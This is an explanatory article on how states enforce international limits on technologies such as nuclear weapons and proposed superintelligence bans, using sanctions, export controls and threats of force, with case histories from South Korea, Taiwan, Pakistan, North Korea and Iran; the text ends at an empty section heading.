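# Enforcing limits on a technology with sanctions, embargoes and military threats when there is no world government

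## How states can coerce one another without a common authority

International limits on technology are rules under which states agree, or try to make one another agree, not to build, own, sell or use something beyond a stated point. Such rules exist for nuclear weapons and for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Several groups have drafted similar rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including bans on artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Within a country, police and courts enforce rules even on people who dislike them, but no body has that authority over states. If a government refuses a limit, or accepts it and cheats, other governments have to apply the pressure themselves. They can cut off its trade, close their banks to it, withhold materials it needs, or attack.

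In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that a new international organisation control every aspect of atomic power, from raw materials to the running of power plants, as Chesterman (2021) recounts in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*. The Soviet Union distrusted Western motives and rejected the plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), created in 1957, was a more modest bargain. It spreads the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not turn it to weapons. Chesterman proposes a similar agency for AI, but he still expects enforcement to rest largely with states.

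### Why states defect, and why they leave enforcement to others

Suppose two rival states have agreed not to build a weapon. Each would most like to be the only one that has it. Its second choice is that neither has it, its third that both do, and its last that only the rival does. Whatever the rival does, building then looks better than abstaining, so both build and both end up with their third choice. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, contrast it with a coordination problem, in which states mainly need to settle on the same standard and shared norms may be enough to keep them to it. They argue that in a prisoner's dilemma norms alone may not last, and explicit rewards and sanctions may be necessary. They expect competition to dominate in AI because commercial advances are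 likely to be put to military use quickly. They also found no clear case in which great powers had agreed to hold back a potent weapon that had no substitute.

The ranking of outcomes is an assumption about what governments believe. A government convinced that a technology would destroy everyone, including its maker, would not want to be the only one to have it, and the dilemma would disappear. For ASI, governments' beliefs about the danger may therefore matter as much as any penalty.

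A similar problem arises over who does the enforcing. Suppose ten states would each gain 20 from stopping a violator, and the necessary sanctions would cost 50 in lost trade. Together the states would gain 200 at a cost of 50, but no single state gains enough to act alone, and each would rather let the others pay, which is known as free-riding. A state that stays out can also take over the trade that the sanctioning states have given up, which keeps the violator supplied. The problem eases when one state would gain enough to bear the whole cost itself. If one of the ten stood to gain 80, the sanctions would be worth the 50 to it even if the others did nothing.

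### The kinds of pressure

The sender is the state or coalition that applies pressure, and the target is the state it pressures. A non-party is a state that has not joined an agreement. Senders may want to bind non-parties as well as members.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. A state using brute force takes or destroys something without the victim's cooperation, while a state using coercion tries to influence the victim's choices by threatening pain that the victim can avoid by giving way. Unlike brute force, which succeeds through use, the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because a state doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. Coercion also requires some room for a bargain, so giving way must be less bad for the victim than the pain the coercing state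 can cause.

Strategists also distinguish punishment, which harms a government for defying a demand, from denial, which makes defiance physically difficult by withholding or destroying what the government needs. Shutting a country out of foreign banks is mainly punishment, while refusing to sell it a machine that it cannot make is mainly denial. A rich or determined government can endure punishment and finish its project anyway. Denial can stop even a government willing to endure any punishment, but only until it finds a substitute.

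Primary sanctions forbid the people and firms of the state imposing them to deal with the target. Secondary sanctions penalise third-country firms that deal with it, which is one way to counter free-riding. An embargo bans the sale of a good, or all goods, to a particular country. An export control requires a licence to send named goods, software or know-how abroad. Controls are most effective at a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain or financial network that few actors control and others cannot quickly replace. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which are needed for the most advanced chips and which only one company, ASML, makes. Forbidden users can still get controlled goods through diversion, the movement of those goods through intermediaries or third countries. The most drastic form of denial is a preventive strike, an attack meant to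 stop a danger that is not yet imminent.

The sender's demand matters as much as the instrument. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop a state from starting something, while compellence is a threat meant to make it stop or undo something. Schelling proposed the second term, for want of a better one, in *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the same book. A state that wants to deter can state its limit and wait, indefinitely if all goes well, but a state that wants to compel has to move first, set a deadline and decide how far the target must go to comply. Often it must start the punishment and keep it up until the target acts, so Schelling concluded that the sender has to be able to tolerate the pressure for as long as it takes to work. A threat far out of proportion to the stakes may deter, since it need not be carried out if it succeeds, but it is of little use for compelling.

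His example of well-chosen pressure dates from June 1945. French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. Expelling them by force would have split the alliance. President Truman instead told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until it withdrew, and the French, who depended entirely on American supplies, gave way. Truman could easily keep withholding supplies, and doing so gave the French no forces to fire on.

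A state threatened with punishment can cross a limit gradually, in steps that are each too small to provoke the punishment. Schelling compared this to a child who is told not to go in the water and dips his feet, then stands, then wades. Limits on a technology are vulnerable to this tactic wherever permitted and forbidden activities differ only by degree.

### When a target complies

A target's choice comes down to a comparison. Let *B* be the benefit of defying, *P* the cost of the punishment to the target, *d* the chance of punishment if it defies, and *c* the chance of punishment if it complies. Defiance is worth *B* − *dP* on average, and compliance is worth −*cP*. The target therefore complies when

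(*d* − *c*) × *P* > *B*.

The chance *d* is the chance that the sender detects a breach multiplied by the chance that it then punishes the breach. Suppose the benefit of defying is 100, the punishment is 300, and both chances are 0.5. Then *d* is 0.25 and the expected punishment is 75. The threat fails because 75 is less than the benefit of 100, even though the full punishment is three times the benefit.

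If the target also sees a 0.2 chance of punishment even when it complies, defiance raises its risk by only 0.05, and the effective threat falls from 75 to 15. The table shows what a sender could do about this.

| Case | Detection | Punishment once detected | Punishment despite compliance | Cost of punishment | Effective threat | Exceeds 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 300 | 75 | No |
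| Poor assurance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 300 | 15 | No |
| Poor assurance, certain detection | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 300 | 90 | No |
| Poor assurance, certain response | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 300 | 90 | No |
| Poor assurance, double severity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 600 | 30 | No |
| Poor assurance, better detection and response | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 300 | 132 | Yes |
| Full assurance, certain detection | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 300 | 150 | Yes |
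| Full assurance, double severity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 600 | 150 | Yes |

Deterring violations requires both detection and a credible response, so even perfect surveillance fails if no response follows. Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects the gains from a breach to outweigh its consequences. He examined four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. Forty years later, Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still called this the fundamental question about compliance with arms control.

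Increasing the severity of a punishment helps least when assurance is poor, because it also makes undeserved punishment worse. A sender relying on severity alone would need a punishment above 2,000 with *c* at 0.2, but only above 400 with *c* at zero. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) reviewed research on crime and concluded that the perceived certainty of punishment influences people's behavior more than any other factor. This finding applies only loosely to governments, because there are few of them and they make decisions collectively.

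Denial lowers the other side of the inequality, the expected benefit. If withheld supplies halve the project's chance of success, that benefit drops from 100 to 50, and the original threat of 75 is enough. Better monitoring can catch more violators and also lower *c* where the danger to a complying state is a false accusation.

### Why a target may expect punishment anyway

Assurance is a credible promise not to punish a target that complies. Monteiro writes in *Why US Power Does Not Deter Challenges* that a target must expect punishment if and only if it defies. A promise to lift sanctions counts as assurance, but a bribe does not, because it adds a reward without reducing the target's fear of punishment.

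*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) identifies several reasons, apart from bad faith, why a target may fear being punished even if it complies. First, a sender may have several disputes with the target but only one penalty for all of them, so conceding on one brings no relief. In August 2023, the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in return for five detainees. Iran released them and the money moved to Qatar, but before Iran could use any of it, Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again. Second, several actors may each be able to punish the target. In 2017, for example, the US Congress limited the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia. Third, a concession can reveal misdeeds that the sender didn't know about. Pauly recommends that senders attach a separate penalty to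 each demand, keep control of partners who might spoil a deal, and show the target how much they already know.

In what he calls the assurance dilemma, steps that strengthen a threat tend to weaken the promise not to punish a target that complies. A larger coalition can do more damage, but it also gives more governments a say in when the damage stops. Concessions can also weaken the target. When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it lost its border fortifications and much of its ability to resist the next demand.

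Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), tested what makes threats and assurances believable in a survey experiment with 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about a fictional crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over islands administered by Japan, and threatened to challenge US forces in the region if it refused. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept or reopened an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam. Chinese superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less believable, and the effect on the threat was about twice as large. When China had kept the earlier deal, respondents found its assurance more believable and its threat not noticeably less so, and they were about 13% less willing to resist.

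On balance, power still helped China in the experiment. Cebul and colleagues caution that this may not hold everywhere, because their typical respondent thought there was an even chance that China would follow through, so extra power could still make the threat much more convincing. If a target is already sure that a threat will be carried out, more power might mostly make it fear further demands. The experiment asked members of the public to imagine a single crisis, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

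Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus modeled crisis bargaining in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017) and found that threats are widely useful in their model, while assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. The inequality leads to a similar conclusion, since a sender gains little by lowering *c* further when the target already puts it near zero. Assurances tend to be hardest to believe in compellence, because the sender has already begun to hurt the target and must promise to stop.

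Unpredictability can strengthen or weaken a threat. Schelling thought that a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable could discourage small probes of an unclear line, but a sender that seems liable to punish on a whim also raises *c*. According to the announcement of a June 2026 talk at the American Academy in Berlin (2026), the US has increasingly embraced unpredictability in its foreign policy, and credibility depends on how foreign leaders interpret signals. The chances in the inequality are likewise the target's estimates, whatever the sender intends.

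### When a sender acts

Pressure is worth applying when the harm it would avert, multiplied by its chance of success, exceeds the sender's losses, including those from retaliation. If a violation would do the sender 1,000 units of harm and sanctions have a 0.2 chance of preventing it, the sender should accept losses of up to 200. Sanctions that lose it 150 in trade are therefore worth imposing, unless the target can retaliate for another 100 and bring the total to 250.

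A target that looks ahead will judge a threat's credibility by whether the sender would still want to act after a breach. Harsher threats can therefore backfire. Suppose the sender in the example doubles the punishment from 300 to 600, but carrying it out would hurt the sender so badly that the chance of its acting on a detected breach falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Even with full assurance, the target's expected loss from defying drops from 75 to 60. A threat to punish a target after it has finished a technology that nobody can take away is also harder to believe than a threat to interrupt the work, because by then punishment achieves little except as a warning to other states.

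Both calculations favour large senders and small targets. If trade worth 10 a year stops between an economy of 1,000 and an economy of 50, the larger loses 1% of its income and the smaller loses 20%. The smaller state can do less to retaliate, and the larger one has less need of partners who might free-ride. These advantages disappear between great powers, and retaliation may be ruinous. Inspections have followed a similar pattern. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that IAEA monitoring applies largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to anything similarly invasive.

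Even powerful states often fail to coerce others. Pauly cites studies in which US threats worked 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the method of counting, and another in which stronger states achieved 36% of their compellent aims. These figures probably understate how effective threats are, because governments that expect to lose tend to give way before anyone threatens them openly. The disputes scholars can count are therefore disproportionately ones in which the target already meant to resist.

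### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The International Court of Justice said in a 1996 advisory opinion that threatening force is unlawful whenever using that force would be, so a state that openly threatens an illegal strike breaches the Charter even if it never carries out the strike.

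The UN Charter gives the Security Council the powers that come closest to those of a common authority. Once the Council has found a threat to the peace, it can order all members to impose economic and diplomatic sanctions under Article 41, and it can authorise military action under Article 42. But any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a decision, so the Council cannot act against any of them or against a state that one of them chooses to protect. China and the United States, the two leading developers of AI, both hold a veto.

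Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence without the Security Council's authority "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is clearly imminent. Few extend it to a danger that is years away, and this is the main legal objection to preventive air strikes on nuclear sites.

Economic pressure has a firmer legal basis. No general rule obliges states to trade with one another, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat a US embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. A state may also respond to another state's breach of international law with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation. A countermeasure must be proportionate, must aim to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance, and may not involve force. Countermeasures are of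 little use against a state that has not joined a treaty, because the treaty does not bind that state and building the restricted technology usually breaks no other rule. States that want to put pressure on a non-party must then rely on measures that are lawful in themselves, which is a problem for draft AI treaties that would penalise non-parties.

Trade agreements narrow that freedom. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to discriminate among fellow members and, with exceptions, not to ban exports. Article XXI of the WTO's main agreement on goods lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in listed circumstances, including trade in nuclear materials or arms, war, and other emergencies in international relations. The United States holds that each member judges for itself when the exception applies.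 A WTO panel rejected that reading in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, and ruled that panels may check whether an emergency exists. Even a state that wins such a case has to rely on its own strength, because the WTO's final sanction is to let the winner raise trade barriers against the loser.

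## Sanctions in general and sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes

Estimates of how often economic sanctions work range from under 5% of cases to about 40%. Researchers largely agree on the history, and their estimates differ mainly because they define sanctions and success differently. Few of the cases concern a dangerous technology. The main exception is nuclear weapons programmes, where the record of sanctions looks better if one counts the programmes that governments never started as well as the ones they did.

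### What counts as success

Most later work begins with the cases that Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) compiled in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. Their 174 case studies run from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat of sanctions against Ecuador after a coup in 2000. Some cases had several targets, or goals that changed over time, so the studies produced 204 outcomes. They gave each outcome two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much sanctions contributed, then multiplied the marks and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. Under this rule, a sender that got everything it wanted with only minor help from sanctions scored 4 × 2 = 8 and counted as a failure, while a partly achieved goal to which sanctions made a modest contribution scored 3 × 3 = 9 and counted as a success.

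Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded by this standard about a third of the time, and that the rate depended heavily on what was demanded.

| What the sender wanted | Successes | Outcomes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| A change of regime, or democratisation | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| An end to a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
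| A weaker military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Another major change of policy | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All goals | 70 | 204 | 34% |

Sanctions also worked better on friends than on enemies. They succeeded in 46% of cases where relations had been cordial and in 19% where relations had been hostile, and seven of the nine successes against hostile states also involved military force or the threat of it. Friends usually have more trade and aid to lose, and less reason to fear that one concession will weaken them in the next dispute. *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, a later essay by Hufbauer covering 224 episodes, again reported success in a third of them and described the standards as "tolerant". *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, reports an academic consensus that sanctions bring some meaningful change of behaviour in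 about 40% of cases.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the Hufbauer study had found among 115 cases. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation was more believable. In 18 cases he thought war, a military threat or a foreign-backed coup explained the outcome better. In another eight the target had made no real concession, six were purely commercial disputes, and three were unclear.

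That left five successes. In these cases, the Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933, Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, El Salvador kept three murderers in prison, Nepal agreed not to buy Chinese weapons, and South Korea cancelled a plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. Five out of 115 is a little over 4%. When Pape also removed 30 entries he thought did not belong in the data, the rate rose to 6%.

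Hufbauer and colleagues counted the sanctions against Rhodesia as a success, but Pape counted them as a failure. Britain and the United Nations imposed the sanctions after Rhodesia's white minority government declared independence in 1965, and white rule ended in 1979. Pape attributed this outcome to guerrillas, because the sanctions had little effect for ten years and the government's position collapsed only after the guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese arms. He was asking whether sanctions can replace force, while Hufbauer and colleagues were asking whether sanctions help, and they accept that sanctions alone seldom achieve even a modest part of a major goal.

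Pape also left out embargoes on strategic goods and other measures meant to weaken an enemy's armed forces rather than change its mind, so his figure covers punishment but not denial. The 51% rate for modest goals is also a poor guide to nuclear cases. According to Pape, the earlier edition of the Hufbauer study classed nuclear non-proliferation as a modest goal, but a government that wants a bomb because it fears invasion would hardly consider giving it up a modest concession.

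Researchers disagree about whether more economic pain produces more compliance. Hufbauer and colleagues found the cost to the target to be one of the better statistical predictors of success. Pape found no significant relationship and pointed to Iraq, which had lost 48% of its national income for more than five years without giving way. He argued that nationalism makes people willing to suffer, that modern states find substitutes for what they can no longer import, and that rulers can shift the burden onto groups with little power. His test included only eight cases in which the target lost at least 4.6% of its income, too few to settle the question.

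*The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023, far more than earlier data covered. The Bundesbank's *How trade sanctions affect bilateral trade while they are in force* (2026) describes a study in which four economists combined an earlier release of the database with trade data for 260 countries. According to the Bundesbank, sanctions cut trade between two countries by more than half on average. Short-lived sanctions caused sharp drops that mostly reversed, while long-lasting ones could reduce trade permanently. Sanctions evidently do economic harm even when they win no concession. Permanent losses may also weaken the sender's leverage, since a target that has found other trading partners has less to gain from relief and less to lose from new sanctions.

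### Threats that never become sanctions

Counts of sanctions, like counts of military threats, leave out governments that give way early. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, concludes that most successful coercion can therefore be expected to end at the threat stage, before sanctions are imposed, and that studies of imposed sanctions will understate how well economic pressure works.

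Suppose 100 governments each value a forbidden programme at 100 and know that starting it will bring sanctions. Eighty depend heavily on the sender and would lose 150, while the other 20 would lose only 30. The 80 never start, and the 20 go ahead despite the sanctions. Every sanction the sender imposes then fails, although its threat has stopped 80 of the 100 programmes. If five of the 80 had doubted the threat, started anyway and given up once sanctions began, the sender's record would be five successes in 25 attempts, or 20%. Doubt about the threat would have raised the measured success rate while making the policy less effective.

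Political scientists built the Threat and Imposition of Sanctions dataset to capture some of the missing cases. It covers 1,412 episodes between 1945 and 2005 in which a government threatened or imposed sanctions. Analyses of these data suggest that threats work better the more the target stands to lose. But the dataset still excludes governments that foresaw the penalty and never provoked a threat. To find those, researchers have to compare governments that had much to lose with governments that had little, and see which started the forbidden activity.

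### Who starts a nuclear weapons programme

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, made that comparison for nuclear weapons. He analysed a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled a dataset of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He argued that sanctions deter a government if it believes the United States will impose them and depends on the United States for trade, aid or military protection.

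The threat was weak at first, because the United States had no record of carrying it out. That changed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 1976 and 1977, Congress passed two amendments that required the United States to cut off aid to countries that acquired equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing used reactor fuel, unless they met certain conditions. Either process can yield material for a bomb. The president could still waive the penalty, but now had to justify doing so.

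Miller found that from the late 1970s dependent states were less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes, but that sanctions did little to stop programmes already under way. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a review of the 2018 book in which Miller developed the argument, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann noted that sanctions had ended only three of 22 programmes (14%) after they had begun. Such a low rate is what one would expect if the governments most afraid of sanctions had never started programmes. Miller argues that imposed sanctions can still succeed when a government has misjudged how likely they were or how much they would hurt.

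The finding has other possible explanations. A country that hosts American troops has more to lose by angering the United States, but it also has less need for its own bomb. Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 partly answers this objection, because many of these alliances were older than the new laws. But other things changed at about the same time. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, points out that the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s and began to restrict sales, so governments that gave up may have lacked equipment as well as feared punishment. Fuhrmann suspects that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took force in 1970, caused part of the effect, although the pattern held when Miller controlled for membership. Andrew Coe argues that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which also worked to keep its allies from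 getting the bomb. There is fairly strong evidence that dependent states held back after the mid-1970s, but weaker evidence on how much of their restraint came from sanctions alone.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan began weapons work before the American threat was credible. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country, and he arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. India had made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor supplied by Canada, so Canada was wary and held up the sale of a power reactor to South Korea. American officials threatened to block financing for another reactor and warned that the whole security relationship was at risk. South Korea cancelled the French plant in early 1976. Pape found the reasons for its decision "quite unclear",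 but credited sanctions because he lacked firm evidence for anything else.

If the United States had carried out its threat to withdraw protection, South Korea would have lost its main defence against the North and wanted a bomb more than before. In the inequality, the punishment would have raised the benefit of defying, *B*, along with the cost, *P*. Washington therefore had to convince South Korea that the United States would stay if the programme ended. *Atomic Assurance* describes a meeting in mid-1977 at which a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested that the United States could solve the problem by giving his country the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The American ambassador thought this made no sense, because South Korea already had one. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, writes that the United States generally managed its allies' doubts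 with a mixture of coercion and reassurance.

Taiwan gave way more slowly. It had begun its programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and ran a Canadian-supplied research reactor that was well suited to making plutonium. In September 1976, under American pressure, it promised to give up reprocessing. Pape scored the case as a failure because Taiwan broke that promise. In 1977 the United States made broader demands, including the dismantling of reprocessing facilities, and it had strong leverage because it supplied the fuel for Taiwan's power reactors. Weapons-related work still resumed in the 1980s. It ended after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States in January 1988 and the United States insisted that Taiwan shut down the research reactor.

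Whether Taiwan counts as a failure or a success depends on whether it is judged in 1976 or in 1988. The threat was strong throughout, but it worked only when the United States knew what Taiwan was doing, first through inspections and intelligence reports and finally through a spy. Taiwan's civilian reactors made it easier to monitor and more vulnerable to sanctions. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that states with nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek the bomb, and attributes this to the same two effects.

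### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan also depended on American aid, but the United States later came to need Pakistan's help. The Pakistani government decided to seek the bomb in 1972, a few weeks after a war with India in which it lost the territory that became Bangladesh. The United States suspended aid in 1977 and resumed it the next year, after France backed out of selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant. By then Pakistan was pursuing enrichment instead, with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a European company. The United States cut off aid again in April 1979.

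In December of that year the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States wanted to arm the Afghan resistance through Pakistan, and in 1981 it waived the sanctions and approved $3.2 billion in aid over six years. A 1985 law made further aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush did so until 1990, when Bush declined. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan by then. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, two weeks after new Indian tests. The United States imposed sanctions on both countries and lifted most of them after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help again.

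Pakistan could reasonably conclude that the chance of lasting punishment was small. American offers of aid also failed, according to Coe, because Pakistan expected to receive the aid whether or not it stopped its programme. Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* compares Pakistan with Taiwan and concludes that a credible threat can halt a programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Both states had depended on the United States, but it repeatedly put a more urgent interest ahead of stopping Pakistan's programme. Pakistan's fear of India also made the bomb unusually valuable, so even steady sanctions might have failed.

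North Korea had hardly any trade or aid to lose. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, it froze plutonium production in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and an easing of sanctions. The freeze lasted eight years and ended after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment, which broke the spirit of the deal. By then, according to Nicholas Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019), the United States had repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised.

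In 2005 the US Treasury labelled Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, a money-laundering concern. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million of North Korean money. Banks elsewhere feared the same treatment and began to refuse North Korean business, so the harm went well beyond the frozen money. North Korea responded by boycotting talks on its weapons, and in October 2006 it carried out its first nuclear test. It then returned to negotiations and got the money back in 2007.

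The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test and tightened them repeatedly until 2017. By then they banned North Korean exports of coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles and capped oil imports, but North Korea had carried out six tests and kept its weapons. China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade, voted for the sanctions but has never wanted pressure severe enough to risk its neighbour's collapse. Highsmith (2023) notes that most US experience with nuclear sanctions in recent decades comes from Iran, Iraq and North Korea. None of the three had close ties to the United States, which fits Miller's finding that the programmes that remain to be sanctioned belong mainly to governments insulated from US pressure.

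### Iran before the 2015 deal

Iran was harder to isolate because it sold oil to much of the world. In 2002 an exile group revealed that the government was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years. The Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in July 2006. Iran refused, so in December the Council banned trade with it in nuclear and missile technology and froze the assets of people and companies involved. Resolutions in 2007, 2008 and 2010 extended the sanctions to arms, banks and shipping.

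These measures made it harder for Iran to buy parts but had little effect on its oil income. The programme kept growing, from a first linked group of 164 centrifuges running in 2006 to about 19,000 installed by late 2013.

American primary sanctions could add little, because the United States had already banned nearly all its own trade with Iran. It had tried secondary sanctions in 1996, with a law to penalise foreign firms that invested in Iranian oil and gas. It then waived the penalties for European firms, and Iran kept its access to Western capital and oilfield technology, as Hufbauer and colleagues observe. The United States made a stronger threat in a 2010 law, under which foreign banks that did business with blacklisted Iranian banks could lose the American accounts they needed for dollar payments. It used similar leverage against banks that hid money from its tax authorities.

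At the end of 2011 Congress extended the threat to foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil. Countries could win exemptions for their banks by significantly cutting their purchases every six months, so buyers such as Japan and India did not have to choose at once between Iran and the United States. In March 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange international payments, disconnected many Iranian banks. In July the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and barred its companies from insuring tankers that carried it. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than a million in 2013. Iran also got less usable money from the oil it still sold, because buyers had to keep most of their payments in local accounts, and Iran could spend that money only on approved goods.

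Iran's economy shrank and its currency lost more than half its value. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president after he promised to seek relief from the sanctions. The United States had also softened its position, signalling in secret talks that it could accept some enrichment in Iran. An interim agreement followed that November. In July 2015 Iran signed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union.

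Iran agreed to cut its operating centrifuges at Natanz to 5,060 for ten years. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% typical of weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium. It also accepted unusually intrusive inspections. By American estimates, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016.

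Sanctions probably contributed a good deal to this agreement. CNAS counts the case as a success, and Fuhrmann suggests that Iran conceded because it had not expected so many countries to join the sanctions. Yet the Security Council had demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and Iran never did. The agreement became possible after Iran's opponents both increased the pressure and reduced their demand.

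### The American exit and its costs

On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear agreement, although the IAEA had found Iran in compliance. American sanctions returned in full that November, including the secondary sanctions on other countries' banks and oil buyers. The administration's 12 demands for a new agreement covered Iran's missiles and support for armed groups abroad as well as its nuclear work, so Iran could no longer expect sanctions relief for nuclear concessions alone.

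While the deal held, the chance of being punished despite complying (*c* in the earlier inequality) seemed low. After November 2018, Iran faced the full American sanctions whether or not it kept to the limits. For those sanctions, *d* and *c* were both 1, so the effective threat, (*d* − *c*) × *P*, was zero however large *P* became. Iran's remaining reasons to comply were its hope of help from Europe and its fear of UN sanctions or an attack.

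Britain, France and Germany tried to keep their commitments under the deal. The EU forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, and the three governments set up a channel for paying Iran without using dollars. Large companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States, and the channel completed only one transaction before its owners closed it. The secondary sanctions that had helped the United States build the coalition against Iran now allowed it to block most of what the other members had promised.

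Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then broke them in steps. It exceeded the stockpile and enrichment limits in July 2019, and reached 20% enrichment in January 2021 and 60% that April. It also cut back inspections. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further. Israel and the United States attacked Iran that month, and again in 2026.

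Supporters of the exit had argued that the main limits would expire within 15 years and that harsher sanctions would win a better deal. The sanctions pushed Iran's oil exports below 500,000 barrels a day at times in 2019 and 2020, but no better deal followed, and by 2024 exports had recovered to roughly 1.5 million. Almost all of that oil went to China, often through small refineries with little business in the United States to lose. Iran might have expanded its programme anyway once the limits expired, but it started expanding more than a decade before the enrichment limit was due to end.

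Miller sees the exit as part of a longer pattern in which the United States acted against governments that had disarmed. Iraq dismantled its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but crippling sanctions stayed in place, and in 2003 the United States invaded in the mistaken belief that the programmes were still active. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal promises about its security. Eight years later the United States backed the NATO air campaign that helped to overthrow its leader, Muammar Qaddafi. The United States had other reasons for acting in Libya, but a government deciding whether to disarm would still notice that Qaddafi was overthrown after he had done so. Iraq's disarmament also changes how to read Pape's best example of failed sanctions, since Iraq had largely complied on forbidden weapons without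 the sanctioning governments knowing it.

To make future promises more believable, Miller recommends involving Congress in agreements early, so that a later government is less likely to abandon them. He also suggests using export credits and clearer legal guidance so that sanctions relief leads to real trade, and putting nuclear demands ahead of other disputes. These steps might help, but they cannot bind a future president who wants to leave an agreement.

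### When the Security Council splits

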